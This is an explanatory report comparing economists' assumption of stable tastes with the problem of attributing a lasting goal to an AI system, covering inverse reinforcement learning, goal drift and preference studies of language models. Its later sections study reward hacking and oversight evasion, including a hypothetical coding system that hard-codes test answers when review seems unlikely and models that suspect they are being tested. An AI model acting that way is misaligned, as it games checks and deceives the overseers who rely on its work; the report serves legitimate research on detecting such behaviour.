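At the first date she spent £2 on tea and £8 on coffee, so *w*<sub>1</sub> is 0.25. At the second she spent £8 on tea and £2 on coffee, so *w*<sub>2</sub> is 4. The increase is 3.75 and her first purchase contained 2 packets of tea, so *k* must be 3.75/2, or 1.875. The economist now has nothing left to adjust. Her second purchase contained 4 packets, so *w*<sub>3</sub> must be 4 + 4 × 1.875, or 11.5, and she should spend £9.20 of her next £10 on tea. If she spends any other amount, he has to give up either the habit rule or his utility function.

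Fixed tastes are the special case in which *k* is zero. With this utility function, they imply that she spends £2 on tea at every date, which her second purchase contradicts. Another rule, in which *w* rises by 3.75 between dates however much tea she drinks, fits the first two purchases equally well but predicts that she will spend £8.86 at the third. So a rule of taste change can exclude some behaviour, just as fixed tastes can, and further purchases can help to decide between rival rules. The explanation loses its content only if the economist may choose a new *k* for every date.

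The habit rule can also be written as a fixed utility function. If *S* is the number of packets she has drunk since the first date, her utility is always (0.25 + 1.875*S*) ln *x* + ln *y*, which has the same form as Becker's extended utility function. Any precise rule of taste change can be rewritten this way, because it specifies a fixed relation between tastes and something else. As with Becker's function, the content comes from being able to check what the tastes depend on, here by counting packets of tea.

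### What the assumption leaves out

Assuming that tastes are fixed does not tell an economist what people want. Herbert Simon, who developed the theory of bounded rationality, argued in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986) that maximization supplies "only a small part of the premises in economic reasoning", and often not the essential part. The rest are assumptions about what people want, believe and expect. Simon thought economists gave too much credit to general principles and too little to these assumptions, and largely lacked the evidence to support them.

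In *Human Nature in Politics* (1985), Simon used business-cycle theories as an example. Suppose all wages and prices rise by 5 per cent. In Keynes's theory, workers mistake the rise in their pay for a rise in what it will buy. In Robert Lucas's theory, businessmen mistake the general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods, so a baker, for instance, bakes more bread. Neither theory needs a change in tastes, and both assume that people otherwise behave much as they do in orthodox economics. Their predictions about booms and slumps come from the assumption about who makes the mistake.

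Simon's argument shows that stable tastes are not enough, but not that economists can do without any assumption about stability. A researcher who finds out what workers want this year can use the finding next year only if their wants stay the same or change in a way she knows. Simon also allowed that people may discover their goals while solving a problem. To predict what they will do, the researcher would have to know how they search as well as what they wanted at the start.

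In *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1985) called tastes intractable but indispensable. Economists need them to explain behaviour, because tastes and expectations together determine choice. They also need them to judge policies, because welfare economists look for arrangements that compromise between people's conflicting preferences. Rosenberg described Becker's theory as a rearrangement of the usual theory of the consumer, since one can derive the usual theory from it. If he is right, an economist who replaces a taste for oranges with a taste for health still has to find out how much people value health. A rule of taste change has the same limitation, since the habit rule predicts nothing until the shopper's first purchase reveals *w*<sub>1</sub>.

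### Rules for changing one's mind

The three models that Bradley sets beside Becker's thesis differ in how much they allow to change, and so in how much they rule out. The strictest allows only information to change. Such a change can reverse a person's preferences between actions, but only in some ways. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) models changes that start with beliefs, assuming that certain conditional preferences stay the same. A conditional preference is what a person would prefer supposing that something is true.

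Suppose a shopper values fresh tea at 10, stale tea at 2 and coffee at 6. If she thinks the tea is fresh with probability *p*, she values it at 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and prefers it to coffee when *p* is above a half. A rumour that lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the tea's value from 8.4 to 4.4, so she switches to coffee. A second shopper has the same values except that she values stale tea at 7. She prefers tea to coffee whether the tea is fresh or stale, so if she switches, something other than her belief about its freshness must have changed.

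Bradley's most permissive model lets fundamental desires change too, so its content has to come from some other restriction, and consistency is a weak one. Suppose someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and then comes to prefer water to tea. To keep her ranking transitive, she has to give up at least one of her other two preferences, but consistency does not determine which. Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* compares Bradley's and Sven Ove Hansson's approaches to this problem of what else to revise when some preferences change. He says Bradley's model is unrealistic and ignores relevant information, such as how similar the options are. He also notes that people often read both models as advice on how to revise preferences. Economists would need separate evidence that shoppers follow the advice.

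In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose that only some properties of the options, which they call motivationally salient, matter to a person at any given time. *M* is the set of salient properties, and *M*(*x*) is the set of those that option *x* has. The person weakly prefers *x* to *y* exactly when *M*(*x*) ranks at least as high as *M*(*y*) in what they call her weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. The weighing relation stays fixed when *M* changes.

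In their example, someone chooses among four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither.

| What matters to her | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie for first, the two plain ones for last |
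| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie for first, the two unhealthy ones for last |
| Neither | All four tie |

There are 75 ways to rank four cakes, counting ties, and this person's ranking must always be one of these four. The model has some content even for an economist who does not know her weighing relation. When a property becomes salient, her preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same. So if she cared only about sweetness and starts to care about health too, she may change how she ranks a healthy cake against an unhealthy one, but not how she ranks two unhealthy cakes.

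Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to say which properties are salient when. They discuss the objection that an economist who decided this after seeing which cake someone took, and who could also invent new properties, could explain any choice. The best protection against this is evidence about salience that does not come from the choices. Dietrich and List mention a person who stops caring whether food is rich, and starts caring whether it is healthy, after suffering from gallstones. An economist could learn about the gallstones from medical records and predict the change before the person next chooses a meal.

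### Institutions that change what people want

Payment may also affect which properties matter to people. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's 1970 comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good they are doing. In 1998 the economist Samuel Bowles argued more generally that markets and other economic institutions shape people's preferences as well as their opportunities. If so, an economist comparing two institutions cannot assume that people would want the same things under both.

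Suppose a parent would gain £5 worth of convenience by collecting her child late from nursery, but would feel £8 worth of guilt, so she arrives on time. The nursery then introduces a £3 fine. If her tastes are fixed, the fine raises the total cost of lateness to £11, and she remains punctual. But if she comes to see the fine as a fee for extra childcare, her guilt may fall to £1. Lateness now costs her £4, so she arrives late. Economists call this crowding out. With her guilt at £1, the fine would have to exceed £4 to keep her punctual.

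A theory in which small fines increase lateness and large ones reduce it rules out many possible results. A defender of fixed tastes could still explain the parent's behaviour by a change of belief, if the small fine persuaded her that lateness does the staff little harm. Asking parents before and after the fine what they think lateness costs the staff would help distinguish the two explanations. A more basic problem, which Grüne-Yanoff points out in his review of Kreps's *Arguing About Tastes*, is that theories of crowding out do not predict which fines will be too small.

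Kreps draws on Bowles's work and on George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton's economics of identity. He opposes both the pragmatists, who think economics can ignore changes in taste unless new information causes them, and the reductionists, who trace changes in taste to a fixed core of motives. He argues against the pragmatists that some ordinary economic questions are about motives, such as whether stock options can make employees care about their company and whether nurses give better care when they find the work worthwhile in itself.

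Kreps also describes Joseph Stiglitz inviting him to give a lecture. In a simple model, Stiglitz can get the right amount of effort from him by combining a fee with a penalty for not turning up. Hosts do not penalize guests this way, and Kreps explains that a penalty could weaken a speaker's own wish to give a good talk. Grüne-Yanoff finds the general case against the pragmatists persuasive, but thinks Kreps's numerical examples show only that such effects are possible.

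Kreps's disagreement with the reductionists is harder to identify. He criticises Becker for preserving unchanging preferences by putting new variables into the utility function. But Kreps writes a person's utility as *u*(*x*; *i*), where *i* is the identity she has in mind. A woman may regard overtime as loyalty to her firm when she thinks of herself as an employee, and as disloyalty to her family when she thinks of herself as a parent. Because *u* can stay fixed while *i* changes, it looks much like Becker's utility function. Kreps also complains that Becker relies too heavily on variables that nobody can observe. This is a stronger objection, but an economist who sees only that the woman worked late cannot observe *i* either.

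Grüne-Yanoff adds that if beliefs and desires can both change, infinitely many combinations of them will fit any choice. Kreps suggests supplementing data on choices with "casual empiricism", meaning small unsystematic samples, intuition or both. Grüne-Yanoff reasonably replies that this cannot justify a model. Kreps has shown that economists sometimes need a theory of changing motives, but he has not provided a way to test one.

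### Causes of choice or summaries of it

Whether a change in behaviour counts as a change in preference also depends on what preferences are. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, defends the view, common among philosophers of economics, that preferences are states distinct from the choices they cause. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado has not shown a liking for wasabi, so a choice alone does not show what someone prefers. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, an economist who explains the choice by the preference is saying that the diner chose the dish because he chose it.

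Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, replies that a disposition to choose can be a cause even if we say nothing about the psychology behind it. She uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which each household moves unless a large enough share of its neighbours belong to its own group. With two groups of about equal size, segregation emerges when the required share is above a third but not when it is below. Lowering the required share below a third would therefore change the outcome, which is what Vredenburgh requires of a cause. Some households may be prejudiced and others may simply want a few neighbours like themselves, but the pattern is the same if they move under the same conditions.

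Beck objects that an experimenter who changed a person's first choice without changing what produced it would have no reason to expect a different second choice. This objection works well against the view that preferences are nothing but choices, but less well against Vredenburgh's view that they are dispositions, since changing a disposition usually means changing something that underlies it. Beck could answer that such a disposition hardly differs from a state that causes choices.

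The two views give different accounts of stability. Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* defends the behavioural interpretation, and Beck discusses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An economist who had watched her only on ordinary days would say that she prefers coffee. When she drinks tea before a meeting, someone who treats preferences as summaries of choice can say either that her preference has changed or, by describing the options more finely, that she always preferred tea before meetings. If the descriptions are fine enough, no two choices are between the same options, so her preferences can never be unstable.

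On Beck's view, her preferences were stable if the same mechanism, sensitive to meetings all along, produced her choice on both days. In that case, the economist had attributed the wrong preference to her. He could find evidence of this in more than her choices, such as what she says about her nerves. Someone who relies on choices alone needs another reason to expect the pattern to continue. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, regard this as a basic problem for any economics that separates itself from psychology, because it still has to justify assuming that preferences are consistent and stable.

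Vredenburgh proposed in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) that revealed preferences explain choices by unifying them rather than by causing them. On this view, stability matters because it lets a single ranking account for a thousand purchases. If each purchase needed a new ranking, the list of rankings would be no shorter than the list of purchases.

Guala and Freese take intermediate positions. Guala treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different people. Freese's *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior* (2008) treats a preference as a simplified description of a person's inner workings as a whole. This description can still support a causal claim, because the person would have acted differently if her inner workings had fitted a different description. On Freese's account, a preference could remain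 stable while the processes behind it changed, as long as the same description still applied.

If a preference is a disposition to choose, the tea drinker may have had the same one throughout, a disposition to spend more on tea the more of it she has drunk. If a preference is a state that causes choice, we still have to ask whether drinking tea changed that state or only made her better at brewing it.

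### Knowing the rule in advance

The strongest reply in defense of fixed tastes is that economists rarely know how tastes will change until they have seen them change. They can assume that *k* is zero before collecting any data, but in the habit example the economist had to estimate *k* from the shopper's purchases. He only guessed that every packet has the same effect and that the effect never wears off.

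Suppose she spends £9 on tea at the third date instead of the predicted £9.20. The economist can still explain her spending by habit if he supposes that part of the habit fades between dates. If two sevenths of the old *w* survives and each packet of tea adds about 1.96, the new rule fits all three purchases exactly. It also makes a definite prediction about the fourth purchase, but if that fails, he can add another parameter. He tests a rule each time, but he never has to give up the idea that she has a tea habit.

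Jacobs thinks economists can no longer defend Michael and Becker's claim that there are no useful theories of how preferences form, because they now have models of habit, status and other influences. Those models exist, but an economist cannot use a model of habit to predict how quickly a particular habit will grow, just as a nursery cannot use a theory of crowding out to work out how large its fine should be. Fixed tastes keep their advantage when the explanation relies on prices posted in shops, but lose it when the explanation relies on a shadow price that the economist also works out afterwards, as with euphoria.

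Economists know a few rates of taste change well enough to apply them to new cases. For example, Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated how fast migrants' old brand preferences fade, and an economist could use that rate to predict how a new group of migrants' purchases will change. For most tastes nobody has estimated such a rate, so an economist who has to make a prediction now will usually do best to assume that tastes won't change.

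## What it takes to attribute one lasting goal to an AI system

Researchers face the same problem as economists when they try to infer an AI system's goal from its behaviour. They usually see the system in separate episodes, such as a conversation, a task or a training trial. A system has a persistent goal if one goal explains its behaviour in many episodes, given what it believes and can do in each. If researchers may name a new goal for every episode, they can explain anything the system does, but they can't predict what it will do next.

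Computer scientists have studied the problem most closely in reinforcement learning. A programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action. The system then learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, to earn as much reward as it can over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policy and tries to work out the reward function from it.

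In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that a common form of inverse reinforcement learning is the same model as the "dynamic discrete choice" models that economists were already estimating. Economists assume that random shocks change how much a person likes each option at every date, while computer scientists assume that the reward function never changes but the agent gains something from varying its actions. Both assumptions imply the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from a record of choices whether tastes fluctuate at random or include a fixed taste for variety.

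### Goals that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016) restate the result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function fits if, in every situation, the system could not get more reward by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. There may be infinitely many such functions, and a constant one always fits. If every situation brings a reward of 5, all policies get the same total, so whatever the system did was optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no number of further experiments can rule out a constant reward function. Economists assume non-satiation to rule out the similar claim that a shopper is indifferent between all bundles.

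An observer who insists on one goal that never changes can still attribute such a goal to any system, using a construction from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). The utility *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the system's policy is to take action *a* after history *h* (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. The system therefore gets 1, the maximum, at every step. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which also maximizes a function of this kind.

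This is almost the same as giving 1 to whatever the shopper bought each day, except that the function now includes the history. *U* is stable, but an observer can't write down its values for tomorrow without already knowing what the system will do tomorrow. Shah was arguing that intelligence alone does not show that a system pursues goals, and he treated whether people will build systems that do as a separate question. His construction shows that stability over time is not enough to attribute a goal. The observer also has to limit what the goal can be about, for example to whether a program works, rather than to the whole history of how the system wrote it.

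### A different goal or a worse planner

These arguments assume that the system does whatever best serves its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write about human preferences, but their argument applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns reward functions into policies, so the observed policy is *p*(*R*). The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Any reward function can then fit any policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

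Preferring the simplest explanation may not be enough to identify a system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose a chess program always makes the strongest move. We could describe it as having the goal of winning and choosing the moves that serve that goal best, or as having the goal of losing and choosing the moves that serve that goal worst. The second description is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses two signs. A description in which the program has no goal and just follows its policy is about as simple.

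Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would find sensible is usually longer than others that fit the same behaviour. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this informally and present the conclusion as a conjecture. The result that any reward function can fit an agent's behaviour does not depend on this conjecture. Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because with a strange enough planner, any reward function can fit its behaviour there too.

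An observer therefore has to assume something about how the agent plans, and the agent's behaviour cannot confirm that assumption. Economists usually assume that people maximize. Engineers can also inspect an AI system's code, training and internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out learning the system's goal from such an inspection.

### The same reward in different environments

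If the observer assumes that the system plans well, she can use a remedy much like Stigler and Becker's. She holds the reward function fixed and varies the environment, as an economist holds tastes fixed and varies prices.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y* a little and pass through it when this takes no extra steps. Its behaviour in the first maze fits both explanations. A second maze shows that the agent values *y*, and another shows that it goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. If each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, the agent stays where it arrives, and no other square is worth anything, then *y* must be worth at least 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 21 per cent, as much as *x*.

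*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) develops a more general method. The reward in each task is *θ* + *R*. The observer knows *R*, the reward for the particular task, such as parking a car. The observer does not know *θ*, which represents what the agent cares about in every task, such as courtesy to pedestrians. In the paper, the agent is a person and the observer is a machine that learns to act on that person's behalf, but the method also works with the roles reversed.

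Suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave for a corridor worth 0, and its *θ* for the room is −0.3. The observer knows only that *θ* is between −1 and 1. She offers nothing for staying and the agent leaves, so *θ* is at most 0. She offers 0.5 and it stays, so *θ* is at least −0.5. She offers 0.25 and it leaves, so *θ* is at most −0.25. Each task halves the remaining range, and after ten tasks it is about 0.002 wide. She can test every room in the same task, so a building with more rooms does not require more tasks.

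An observer who cannot choose the tasks learns less. Amin and colleagues consider an observer who predicts the agent's behaviour in each new task and sees the right answer whenever she is badly wrong. With *d* unknown values and a tolerance of *ε*, they prove that she can limit her bad mistakes to the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*), whatever tasks come up. But she may never find out *θ*. If the same task keeps coming up, she can predict the agent perfectly by copying what it did the first time, without learning anything more about its goal.

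The results of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let us count how much behaviour a fixed reward rules out. They study an agent that randomizes but takes better actions more often, and they assume the observer knows exactly how often it takes each action. Suppose there are 10 situations, with 3 possible actions in each. The reward function has 30 numbers, but the observer has only 20 independent frequencies to fit, because the three frequencies in each situation add up to 1. For any set of positive frequencies, there is a reward function that fits, with 10 numbers left free, so behaviour in a single environment cannot test whether the agent has a fixed reward.

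The free numbers can shift reward between the present and the future. If the agent gets a bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving that cancels the bonus after discounting, its choices don't change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a similar model in a fixed environment, this shift is the only ambiguity in the reward, apart from rewards for things the agent never does.

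If the observer also sees the agent in a second environment, where the same actions have different effects, she has 40 frequencies. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant that affects no choice. Apart from that constant, 29 numbers determine the reward function. They have to fit 40 frequencies, which leaves 11 restrictions that the behaviour could violate. If it violates any of them, either the agent did not have the same reward function in both environments or another of the assumptions is false. If each environment could have its own reward function, there would be no restrictions.

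In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues showed how an observer can check, before seeing any behaviour, whether two environments differ enough. With *n* situations, a matrix built from the effects of actions in the two environments must have rank 2*n* − 1, or 19 in the example. The choice of environments can also greatly affect whether a learned reward function works elsewhere. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids in which a reward function learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned only in the second may fail in the first.

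Rolland and colleagues also found that observing an agent in any number of environments cannot reveal how much it values something that changes independently of the agent and of everything else, as the weather might. An agent may value sunshine, but this affects none of its choices if it can do nothing about the weather. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behaviour until it gains some control over the weather. By the same reasoning, researchers may learn nothing from an AI system's behaviour about how much it values something it has never been able to influence.

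### What one goal rules out in a third episode

Suppose an AI system has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests. It can repair the fault, or take a shortcut by adding code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In episode 1, the instructions put the chance that a reviewer will read the code at 80 per cent, and the system repairs the fault. In episode 2, they put the chance at 10 per cent, and the system takes the shortcut.

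An observer could say that the system's goal was good software in episode 1 and finishing quickly in episode 2. This explanation fits both episodes, but if the observer can choose another goal for episode 3, it doesn't rule out any behavior in that episode.

She could instead attribute one goal to the system, which is to save effort without getting caught. The shortcut saves effort worth *s* and brings a penalty of *L* if the reviewer reads the code. If the system believes the stated chance of review, *p*, it should take the shortcut when *pL* is less than *s*, or in other words when *p* is less than *s*/*L*. The first two episodes show that *s*/*L* is between 0.1 and 0.8. If the effort and the penalty are the same in episode 3, the two explanations allow the following behaviour:

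| Stated chance of review in episode 3 | One goal, with the stated beliefs | A new goal for each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Shortcut only | Either |
| 50% | Either | Either |
| 90% | Repair only | Either |

If the system takes the shortcut when the stated chance is 90 per cent, the observer has to give up either the claim that it has a single goal or her assumption about what it believes. She would need to run each episode many times, because developers usually run language models with some randomness, and one surprising choice could be random.

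### What counts as the same agent

The example assumes that the same system acted in all three episodes. Economists seldom have to ask whether the person who shopped on Monday is the same person who shopped on Tuesday. With a language model, that question has several possible answers, and the one an observer chooses affects what would count as evidence against a lasting goal.

A researcher could treat all runs of the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds to text, as one agent. The prompt is then part of the agent's circumstances, like prices for a shopper. This makes it demanding to claim that the agent has a lasting goal, because the same goal has to explain what the model does when one prompt asks it to teach algebra and another asks it to play a villain. "Doing what the prompt asks" might cover both, but this goal has little content unless the researcher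 decides what each prompt asks for before seeing the response.

She could also require the same prompt and memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with a written description and a store of memories. One such agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and *AI Wellbeing* argues that its behaviour would be very hard to explain without that goal. With a different description, the same weights might have produced an agent with no interest in a party, so it makes sense to attribute the goal to the whole combination. But if every change to the text creates a new agent, two episodes with different texts can never conflict. The same problem arose with the woman who drank tea before meetings.

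Training changes a model's weights, so an observer who asks whether a goal survives training has to treat successive versions of the model as one agent. This case is the closest to asking whether a person's preferences stay stable while they are growing up. The observer also has the least reason here to assume that the goal stays the same, since developers train models to change how they behave.

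Copies of a model with the same weights are the closest case to identical tastes. An economist can only assume that Ruth and Clare have the same tastes, whereas an engineer can check that two copies have the same weights. If the copies run on the same software and settings but consistently behave differently, the difference must come from the text or other input they received. However, sharing weights does not guarantee sharing a goal. If one copy is prompted to negotiate for a buyer and the other for a seller, they may pursue opposite results.

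### Beliefs as the free parameter

An engineer can check a model's weights much more easily than its beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a system strategically deceptive requires claims about both its beliefs and its goals, and that the evidence may not settle these claims for current language models. They found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts something it said in another conversation may therefore have been honest both times.

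Suppose the coding system takes the shortcut in episode 3 although the instructions give a 90 per cent chance of review. A defender of the single goal can say that the system suspected a test in which nobody would read the code. If it gave such a test a probability of *q*, it expected a review with probability 0.9(1 − *q*). If *s*/*L* is 0.4, the shortcut was the better choice if *q* was above about 56 per cent.

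If nothing limits the beliefs an observer can attribute to a system, this defence works for any action and any goal. She can always suppose that the system expected its action to bring about the outcome it valued most and every other action to bring about the outcome it valued least. If the system is indifferent between all outcomes, the defence is unnecessary.

Someone explaining behaviour can therefore keep attributing a fixed goal by positing an unobserved belief, just as they can keep assuming fixed tastes by positing an unobserved shadow price. In both cases, they can infer the belief or price from the behaviour itself, as with a virtual price. The comparison is this report's inference, and neither Smith and colleagues nor Stigler and Becker make it.

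The comparison also suggests a way to restore some content. A missing price for salt could not explain the shopper's purchases when she bought the same amount of salt each time. Similarly, a constant suspicion of being tested cannot explain the system's behaviour. If *q* were the same in every episode and less than 1, the system would have expected a review with probability 0.8(1 − *q*) in episode 1 and 0.9(1 − *q*) in episode 3. It would then have repaired the fault when a review seemed less likely and taken the shortcut when one seemed more likely, which no fixed value of *s*/*L* can explain. So a defender of the single goal has to claim that the system became more suspicious between the two episodes, and should be able to say why.

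Smith and colleagues suggest testing such a claim by putting a model in closely related scenarios that should change its beliefs, and seeing how its actions change. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. For the coding system, researchers could replace an obviously invented company name with a realistic one and leave the stated chance of review at 90 per cent. If the system then repairs the fault, this supports the claim that it had suspected a test, although the name might also have changed its goal. Researchers could also ask the system whether it thought it was in a test, but if it may be deceptive, they would have to explain its answer like any other behaviour.

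## Evidence on whether AI systems keep the same goals across episodes

Researchers have recently changed a language model's beliefs and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly, which is close to the test proposed for the coding system. Most of the older evidence comes from asking models what they prefer.

### Coherent answers to one kind of question

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

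They then fitted a random utility model, like the ones economists use for shoppers, except that the randomness is between one model's answers instead of between people. Event *x* has an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*², and the language model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²) ),

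where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Suppose every variance is 0.5. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a bicycle's, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time. If the bicycle's is 1 higher than an umbrella's, the model should choose the parrot over the umbrella 98 per cent of the time. Two comparisons therefore predict a third, and the prediction can fail.

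Such predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled groups of three events formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, which is a rough counterpart of identical tastes. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text.

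For these results, the researchers kept the wording of the question fixed and averaged over the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the parrot when it comes first, but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so the researchers would record a mild preference for the parrot. An observer could equally say that the model's ranking changes with the order. Averaging hid the same kind of inconsistency in Becker's random shoppers.

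Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. A random choice among four paintings would match 25 per cent of the time, so the ranking seems to carry over to open-ended questions, but only partly.

Their most widely quoted finding shows the same difficulty. The utilities they fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model, when asked directly, may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's. That answer may be insincere, or the ranking may apply only to questions with two options. Evidence from inside the models doesn't settle which explanation is right. In larger models, a simple formula applied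 to internal activity predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, but the researchers had fitted that formula to answers to the same kind of two-option question.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that are supposed to show which culture's values a model shares. The assumptions are that the result reflects the model and not the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture. They found that answers shifted with the form of the question, and concluded that this way of measuring values has serious limitations.

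Both studies can be right, because a model might have one consistent ranking when it has to answer "A" or "B" and a different consistent ranking when it has to rate each option out of ten. Each ranking would pass the test for cycles, but a researcher who used one to predict the other would often be wrong. Khan and colleagues ask the more demanding question for an observer who wants to attribute a lasting goal, because a goal that depends on the format of a survey is unlikely to predict what a model does with a faulty program.

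### Goals that fade during a long task

A language model agent's instructions usually state a goal, so researchers can check whether the agent keeps to that goal during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, compared agents' choices with a neutral baseline in two situations. In one, something in the environment pushed the agents towards a competing goal. In the other, the agents had already spent time on another goal as a means to the original one.

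Arike and colleagues found that all the agents they tested drifted more from their goals when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the researchers put them under adversarial pressure, though some agents kept to their goals much better than others. They also found evidence that agents copy patterns more as the text of the episode gets longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal.

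The weights do not change during such an episode, but the text the model is responding to does, so drift need not mean that a lasting goal has changed. A system that always tends to continue whatever pattern it sees would follow its instructions early on, when the text contains little else, and later follow its own recent actions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) similarly distinguishes "stationary" traits, which stay the same during a conversation, from "reflective" traits, which mirror the model's earlier behaviour in it. It found that truthfulness and harmfulness could be stationary in some contexts and reflective in others.

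One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to give a new agent the original instructions and an invented record in which it has already spent fifty steps pursuing something else. The agent should return to the instructions if its goal comes from them, but continue the invented pattern if it mostly imitates.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores its answers. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend behaves exactly like one that tries to get a high score. An observer can't tell the two apart, however many such episodes she watches.

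*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, describes a way to separate a model's pursuit of what the grader rewards from its pursuit of what users prefer. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature of code and users prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

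One of the features was how the model builds a list in the programming language Python, which it can do with a compact "comprehension" or a longer "for-loop". In a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the measure as

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't.

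If one copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model tends to use comprehensions regardless of what anyone wants, both rates might be 70 per cent, and the gap is zero. If it follows users' wishes over the grader's, the gap is negative.

The opposing preference is essential. In early experiments, the researchers taught a model the preferences of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership wanted to obey the law, and started using comprehensions. Its goal had not changed, but an observer would have thought it was trying to obey the law.

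The researchers taught these beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model might suspect it was being tested. In one transcript they selected, a model that saw the grader's preference in its prompt sided with users because it reasoned that this was what graders would really reward.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. It also gave a grader gap of 86 points instead of 33 for a version that another research group had trained to cheat on tests. The change was much smaller for a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly.

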